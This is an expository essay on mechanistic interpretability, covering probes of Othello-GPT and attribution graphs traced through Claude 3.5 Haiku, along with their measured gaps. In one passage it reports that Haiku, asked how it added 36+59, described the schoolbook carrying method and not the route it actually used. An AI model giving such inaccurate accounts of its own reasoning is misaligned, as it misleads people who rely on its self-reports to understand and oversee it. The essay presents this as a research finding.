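Let *m* be the moves so far in a game of Othello, *z* the activations in a middle layer, and *y* the moves that the network predicts. The network computes *z* from *m* by some procedure *f*, and *y* from *z* by another procedure *g*:

$$m \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; y$$

A probe decodes the state by finding a function that turns *z* into the true board. If editing *z* changes *y* in the way the rules of Othello require, then *g* depends on the information that the probe reads. Neither result describes *f* or shows how *g* uses the board. The local rules that Lin and Singh and their colleagues found are attempts to describe both *f* and *g*.

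This division is also a simplification. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build the board while others are already using it. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from a single layer, but they have to edit several to control it. Li and colleagues' original edits worked best across five layers.

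In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue that decoding board states tells us little about how a network captures the rules that connect them. They found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones in Othello-GPT. A second method, which needs no labelled examples, uses how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% after another network had separated the features, compared with 50% by chance. These results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work.

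The standard that the modular addition network met includes predicting a network's outputs. For Othello-GPT, doing this is weak evidence that we understand its algorithm. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions, so anyone who knows the rules can say which moves it will favour without looking inside. The remaining 0.06% are more interesting, but knowing that the network represents a board does not help to predict them. Lin and colleagues suspect that they are rare positions for which the local rules give the wrong answer, but they had not tested this.

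Othello-GPT therefore does not satisfy premise 1, even though researchers have spent years on this small network and its game is simple. It is not evidence of essential opacity either, because much of what they have found since 2023 is rules that anyone can read, and Singh and colleagues' program can find hundreds of them automatically. A complete explanation might be a catalogue of thousands of such rules and their exceptions. As with the word table in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, people could read any entry in it, but it would be too long to learn, so whether it would satisfy premise 1 depends on how strictly one reads Humphreys's "all".

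## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through a production model

A catalogue of every rule in a large language model would be far longer than one for Othello-GPT, so researchers at Anthropic tried to explain such a model one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., March 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Haiku tests premise 3 more directly than GPT-2 small does, because it was a product in everyday use.

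### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

To get round polysemantic neurons, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the output of the MLP layers using features that are seldom active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the transcoder's imitation of the real MLP output $y^\ell$. Then:

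$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the stream for each feature. JumpReLU keeps the sum if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the contributions to this layer from its own features and those of earlier layers.

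Training reduces the sum of two losses. The first is the squared difference between $y^\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$, summed over the layers. The second is a penalty on active features. It grows with a feature's activation and the size of its output weights but soon levels off, so it depends mainly on how many features are active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

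Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model passes the signal along step by step.

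### From substitute to graph

The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the MLP layers, and its mistakes build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace each MLP output with the transcoder's imitation, plus an error term equal to whatever the imitation missed.
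3. They freeze two things at their recorded values: the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its stream before each component.

On this prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original. That is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it. The purpose of these steps is to make influences between features linear. A frozen attention head simply takes a fixed weighted sum of the streams at earlier positions, and the transcoder has replaced the MLP neurons, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The input $h_t$ to a feature *t* is then a plain sum of contributions from every source *s*:

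$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s\to t} \qquad\qquad E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is its effective weight on the target, summed over every path from source to target, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy information between positions. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the "Austin" feature's input. If all the other sources together contribute 1, the input is 3.

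An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the error terms, and each edge is one value of $E_{s\to t}$. Error nodes influence other nodes, but no edges lead into them, so a trace that reaches one stops there. The graph also does not explain the frozen attention patterns.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If *M* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

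$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. They then remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. What remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The last step is to group the features by hand. In one example, a small 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", given the first letter, N. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit, called a supernode. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

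Another researcher might group the features differently. Lindsey and colleagues limit this freedom by labelling and grouping the features before they measure the effect of any intervention. They then test the graph on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Some of the resulting changes are not evidence for the graph, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values that must agree with it. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

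### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. It might also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes names of capitals. Together, these led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to "Austin" that skipped the Texas step.

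Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the model alone would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Makelov and colleagues' dormant routes are also less of a worry here than with a trained direction, because the California features came from a prompt on which they are normally active and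 nobody had trained them to change the answer. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs without intervention. "The model reasons in two steps" is therefore only part of the explanation.

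Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they have applied the method to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, report that Gemma 2, a much weaker model with 2 billion parameters, also activates Texas features before features that promote "Austin", and that it has shortcuts too. The mechanism is therefore not unique to one company's model. The group describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about states and capitals in general. For premise 3, this means researchers can find a mechanism at work on a given prompt in a deployed model, but they need to do further work to learn how widely the model uses it.

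### A rhyme chosen in advance

When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models produce one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a final word that both rhymed and made sense.

The important features were instead active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the final word several tokens later.

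To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The candidate word also influenced the words that led up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which set up "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they let it rewrite the whole line after an intervention, it often restructured the sentence to reach the new ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, it ended the line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, it described shelves as "vibrant and green".

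The feature labels are approximate. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit", one of the sample lines ended with "a timid hare", so the features may represent the animal as much as the word. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words, or the model does not always plan.

Researchers in the modular addition and Othello studies benefited from already understanding the task. Here they expected the wrong mechanism and found evidence against it by following the graph. This makes it less likely that attribution graphs merely confirm what researchers expect, which is a reasonable suspicion about any method in which people group features by hand.

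### Two routes to 95

Addition allows a direct comparison with the toy networks. To answer "36+59=", Haiku used parallel routes of differing precision. An approximate route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced an estimate near 92. Another route used only the last digits, and its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promoted sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results. For example, a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95.

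Features like the one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" work like entries in a memorised table of sums, and Ameisen and colleagues can explain why the model needs them. Before the threshold, a feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature meant to detect a sum of 5 should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left-hand side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. Therefore, no feature can detect sums in a single step, and the table entries provide the intermediate step.

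The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for the last digits disrupted the last-digit route and left the approximate one largely intact, and suppressing the approximate features had the opposite effect. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model confidently answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, for 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these exact numbers. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but, unlike a complete explanation, did not reliably predict the new answer.

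When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, instead of the method it had used.

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so the researchers could record each feature's activity on all of them. This revealed errors in their labels. They had mislabeled the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as "the sum ends in 5" when they relied on examples of text alone. Similar mistakes in the other two cases would be much harder to notice, because nobody can list every text about Texas or rabbits.

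The addition features also work outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same table feature helped Haiku predict the year 1995. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than more sums would be, though the researchers do not know what causes the model to add when it processes a citation.

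Finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition, the task the clock algorithm performs, with 10 in place of 113. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, in a way that fits a clock algorithm. Citing earlier work, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 even when asked which month is four months after June, where the calendar would suggest a period of 12.

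Ameisen and colleagues think their features show essentially the same method, in high-precision and low-precision versions. But some features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. A curve along which the model arranges numbers may then appear in the graph as separate table entries. The representation found in toy networks therefore seems to recur in large ones, which supports premise 3, but researchers have not fully worked out how the two descriptions of addition fit together.

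### When to break a line

A later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), combined the two kinds of description to study how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or court rulings. It is one of the fullest accounts of any behaviour in a production model.

The task is easy for a person who can see the page, but a language model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters each contains. One of Gurnee and colleagues' test passages has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line already has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model has to count the characters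 so far, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They then built an attribution graph from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder. The graph contained features for the position in the current line and the width of the previous line. These activated features for the distance to the end of the line, which combined with features for the next word to promote a line break.

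Ten features tracked the position in the line, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Because the ranges overlapped, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the features were parts of a continuous structure. They averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. Such a curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies a position on it.

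Placing the counts along a curve in only six dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, neighbours would be hard to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous values. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers changed only its position on it. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

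$$a' = a - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{c}$$

This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

### Twisting the curve

The model stores a line's width as a position on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. Certain attention heads compare a position on one curve with a position on the other to determine whether the current line is nearly full.

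Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles, as in the clock algorithm. If a head turns the circle of counts forward by five places, a count of 45 lands on the same point as a width of 50. The score that determines where a head attends is highest when two such points coincide, so this head attends to the previous line break when about five characters remain. The same rotation works for a width of 80, where the head responds at a count of 75. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the weights of these heads, which they call boundary heads, twist one curve along the other in this way.

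This would not work with a straight line, because weights can only stretch or shift a line. The product of a count and a width would keep growing as either increased, instead of peaking where the two nearly match.

The model also needs more than one boundary head. The first one the researchers examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so they predicted that there must be others with different offsets, and found them. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

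The final decision, whether to break the line, is simpler. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of characters left, so on a graph of one quantity against the other, a single straight boundary separates the cases where the model should break the line from those where it should not. On real text, scores based on a boundary in three dimensions ranked a line-break position above another position about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

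Counting the characters was the most complicated part. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Their outputs add up to the curve, which no single head produces on its own. A count read from these five heads explains 93% of the variance in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97%.

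### Predicting an illusion

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to find a way to make the model miscount. They noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend instead to "@@" in records of changes to computer code. There, "@@" marks a sensible place to restart the count. If the account is right, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

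The heads attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters into the aluminum passage, where the model had originally given a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered that probability only moderately, but a few, nearly all associated with code, lowered it a great deal. The drop tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the pair.

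This error would have been hard to think of without knowing the mechanism, unlike the one that Wang and colleagues predicted in GPT-2 small. Predicting new failures from a mechanism is part of the standard that the modular addition network met, and here researchers did it in a commercial model.

Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens. They explained the choice of the next word only with features, not geometry. Unusually, they could wrap any text to any width and knew the true count at every token, so they could check the model's internal quantities almost as thoroughly as researchers had checked the Othello board. They suspect the mechanism was so clear because models are very good at this task, which is common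 in their training data.

Of the four cases, this one supports premise 3 most strongly. The explanation covers a behaviour across many texts and widths, rather than one answer to one prompt. It also uses ideas familiar from small models. The boundary heads compare numbers by rotating one set of points to line up with another, much as the clock algorithm adds by rotation. Researchers knew from small networks what such a mechanism might look like, though they still had to find it in Haiku.

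### Line breaks in open models

In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the character count. The third column gives the share of the count's variance that the best probe explained.

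| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe, best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |

In every model except GPT-2, the average activations for the different counts formed a smooth curve, and three dimensions captured at least 93.9% of its variation. In Haiku, a probe just after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, whereas the signal in the open models was weaker and peaked later.

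The largest GPT-2 predicted fewer than a third as many line breaks as the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes this gap mainly to differences in training data. A mechanism found in one large model may therefore be weak or missing in another trained on different text.

The count is about equally easy to read in both Pythia models, yet the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. Counting is evidently not enough, and the smaller model presumably fails at a later step, such as comparing the count with the width. T-Tech's study reproduces the curve but not the rest of the mechanism, because its evidence is correlational and does not cover the boundary heads. It also uses a single width. Once a model has worked out that width, the count and the number of characters left carry the same information, so a probe cannot show which the model represents.

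To go beyond correlation, Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to improve the curve itself, moving its activations closer to an ideal helix without rewarding correct line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. Training on the helix should not have helped if the curve had nothing to do with line breaks.

However, the improved geometry does not explain the whole gain. Todd and colleagues used the same kind of training on the question about months, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. They then copied only the sharpened representations of the numbers into the original model, which raised its accuracy only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. The training must therefore have changed something outside the geometry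 it targeted, something missing from the existing account of how the model does this arithmetic.

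## What attribution graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph contains the part of a computation that researchers managed to follow. The optimist's argument also depends on how much is left out and whether better tools reduce that amount. *Circuit Tracing* reports several measurements of what is left out, most of them on the 18-layer research model rather than on Haiku, and describes prompts on which the method failed.

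### How closely the transcoder imitates the model

A cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction error is the size of its mistakes relative to the MLP output it imitates. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. Haiku was harder to imitate, and its largest transcoder had an error of 21.7% even though it used an average of 235 features per token, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model's.

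Mistakes in one layer become part of the input to the next, so even an error of 11.5% can have a large effect. To measure this, the team replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, without any correction, and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. It did for 50% of the test prompts. The team kept the original attention layers, so the test covers only the MLP part of the computation.

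The prompts were also atypical. The team took random passages from a public dataset and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed near-certain tokens, on which the substitute would presumably do better, and tokens the original model gets wrong, on which the substitute might do worse. The 50% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the two models would agree on ordinary text. Outside Anthropic, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small, which it describes as consistent with Anthropic's results.

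### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

Error nodes cut some traces short, and Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this affects a graph. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt.

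The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. Suppose that a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises the logit of the answer, while error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step. Completeness is then 0.8, but only about half of the influence on the answer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) can be traced back to the prompt through features alone.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, although these figures may describe only that graph, not an average. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of transcoder left almost the same amount unexplained at each step, so the difference in the replacement score must come mainly from the number of steps. In another example, the average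 path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. A rough calculation supports this, since 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, both close to the reported scores. The cross-layer transcoder apparently scores better because it gives shorter explanations, which is an advantage only if the model itself takes that few steps.

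Pruning lowers the scores because whatever it removes is counted as error. In an example that apparently also comes from the 18-layer model, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. At the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and at a harsher setting it had 27 nodes and scored 0.58.

The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still. The researchers left out features they considered necessary but boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the remaining features explain, so there is no such figure for the diagram of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

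### Computations that the graphs miss

These scores also leave out anything that the method holds fixed, most importantly attention. For the passage about Aunt Sally, Haiku's graph has edges directly from features for "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". A researcher can see from these edges that Haiku copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their result could be considered a step backward.

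They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to the letter "B" appearing in the prompt, but does not show how Haiku picked out 1945, which is the interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

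Error nodes can hide a computation completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write malware that would search for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated those features. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder had learned from ordinary text and the request looked nothing like it. But people who disguise harmful requests will often write unusual text, and investigators would especially want to understand how the model responds to it.

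The graphs also leave gaps because they include only active features. In Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so an explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan has to mention features that are *inactive*. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and nearly all are irrelevant. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and concentrating on features active in at least one of the two. This works if somebody already suspects which comparison to make, but the main attraction of attribution graphs was that they did not require such a guess.

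The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represented a particular kind of context. Researchers compensate by grouping features by hand, but a group that fits one prompt may not fit the next, which makes it difficult to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

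That matters because a graph explains one answer, and a general account of the model would have to hold for every prompt. In principle, the transcoder's weights provide one. The direct connection from feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the same weight on every prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s\to\ell}\Big)\cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

The sum covers the layers that *s* writes to before *t* reads the residual stream. Most of these weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share that stream. Almost any two features overlap somewhat, so the formula connects them even if they are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of the very largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

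Ameisen and colleagues filter out such connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. After this correction, many more of the strongest connections made sense for a feature that promotes the names of games. But the correction also hides suppression. If *s* always keeps *t* inactive, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a value of zero. The weights were easiest to read for two-digit addition in Haiku, where the team could restrict the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

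### Testing whether the mechanisms match

Even a graph without error nodes could be wrong, because the transcoder might produce the right activations by a different method than the model uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, where many algorithms give the same result.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by switching off each feature in the graph for each of 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. The researchers do not name the model in that part of the paper. The test ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

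A stricter test compared the 18-layer model with its local replacement model. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The squared difference between them was about 0.4 of the response's squared size. The errors compounded over later layers, where the direction of the predicted response became gradually less accurate and its size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because they freeze the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream. They also froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test leaves out any differences that attention would have caused.

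These results fit the researchers' other experiments. If a group of features captured all of a mechanism, setting the group to zero should remove the mechanism, but the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the model's answer. They conclude that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. Such interventions can show that "Texas" features help produce "Austin", but they are too crude to confirm the sizes of individual edges.

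Cross-layer transcoders are also prone to misrepresenting a computation with several steps as one with a single step. Suppose a network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is 1 or −1, and has to detect when *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Its first layer has four neurons, one for each way that either pair can differ, and its second layer has one neuron, which fires if both pairs differ. A faithful transcoder would have five features, one for each neuron, and an average of 1.25 of them would be active over the sixteen possible inputs.

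A cross-layer transcoder could use a lookup table instead. It would have twelve features in the first layer, one for each input in which at least one pair differs, and each feature would write the correct output for both layers. This would reproduce both layers perfectly with an average of 0.75 active features per input, and the second step would disappear from the graph. A researcher would conclude that the network had memorised its answers, although switching off the second-layer neuron in the real network would stop it from giving those answers.

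The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends mainly on the number of active features, so it would favour this lookup table. The penalty increases only slightly when a feature writes to another layer, because it uses the combined length of all the feature's output weights, and two equally long sets of weights have a combined length only 1.4 times that of one. However, a lookup table needs a feature for every combination of inputs. With twenty pairs instead of two, it would need about a trillion features. In a language model, this mistake should therefore be most likely for common or memorised phrases, for which a few features can cover most cases.

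The graph for the prompt about Copenhagen may leave out steps that the model takes. With separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange, so it is unfaithful if the exchange takes place in the model, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" in Haiku's graph is similarly uncertain, because it could come from either Haiku or the transcoder. The Texas step is better supported, because the transcoder tends to remove such steps and because swapping Texas for California changed Haiku's own answer.

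Another way to test a transcoder is to apply it to a mechanism researchers have already found by other means. Goodfire did this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had previously found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder also had features related to large numbers, but the most influential one promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, and could favour 62 even after 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Together, many such features might amount to the rule that Hanna and colleagues described, but they divide up the work differently from the neurons. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and measured each in isolation, which may explain some of the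 difference.

### Explaining where attention goes

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question. The score that a head at position *i* gives to position *j* depends on a product of the streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, with one from each position:

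$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\;\, v_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_m(i)$ is the activation of feature *m* at position *i*, and $v_m$ is the feature's direction. A researcher can list the feature pairs that contribute most to the score and see why the head attended where it did.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. An earlier set of heads, which attended from first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr", had brought the information about "Aunt" to "Sally".

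This is the same two-stage arrangement as in the toy models, which is good evidence for premise 3. But the toy models' heads matched exact repetitions of a token, whereas Haiku's also used the kinds of words involved. The new account is incomplete too. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. They also left open how the heads use position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

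For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers supported this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to option A or C. This finding explained the step that frozen attention had concealed. When they then tried to find out how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, the graph suggested that features for the end of World War II in the question combined with features for 1945 in the option, but error nodes hid the details.

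The method also led to an unexpected finding about how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two were compatible, and another set did so when they clashed. Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In the earlier kind of graph, the yellow and red questions would have looked confusingly similar, because information flowed from "banana" in both and the main difference was which heads carried it.

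To know which attention head is responsible for an edge, a researcher has to separate the routes that information can take between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with twelve heads per layer, information can cross ten layers by more than 100 billion routes, even ignoring the positions where it might stop on the way. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by switching from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream at each layer as a small set of active features, so that every edge spans a single layer. Unlike transcoders, autoencoders do not replace the MLP layers, so influence through those layers is no longer linear. The resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. The alternatives the team tried kept the edges simpler but produced graphs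 dominated by error nodes.

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions, so it may attend to one word because its score for another is low. The method gives the scores for every position, but researchers have to look through them by hand to find important cases of suppression.

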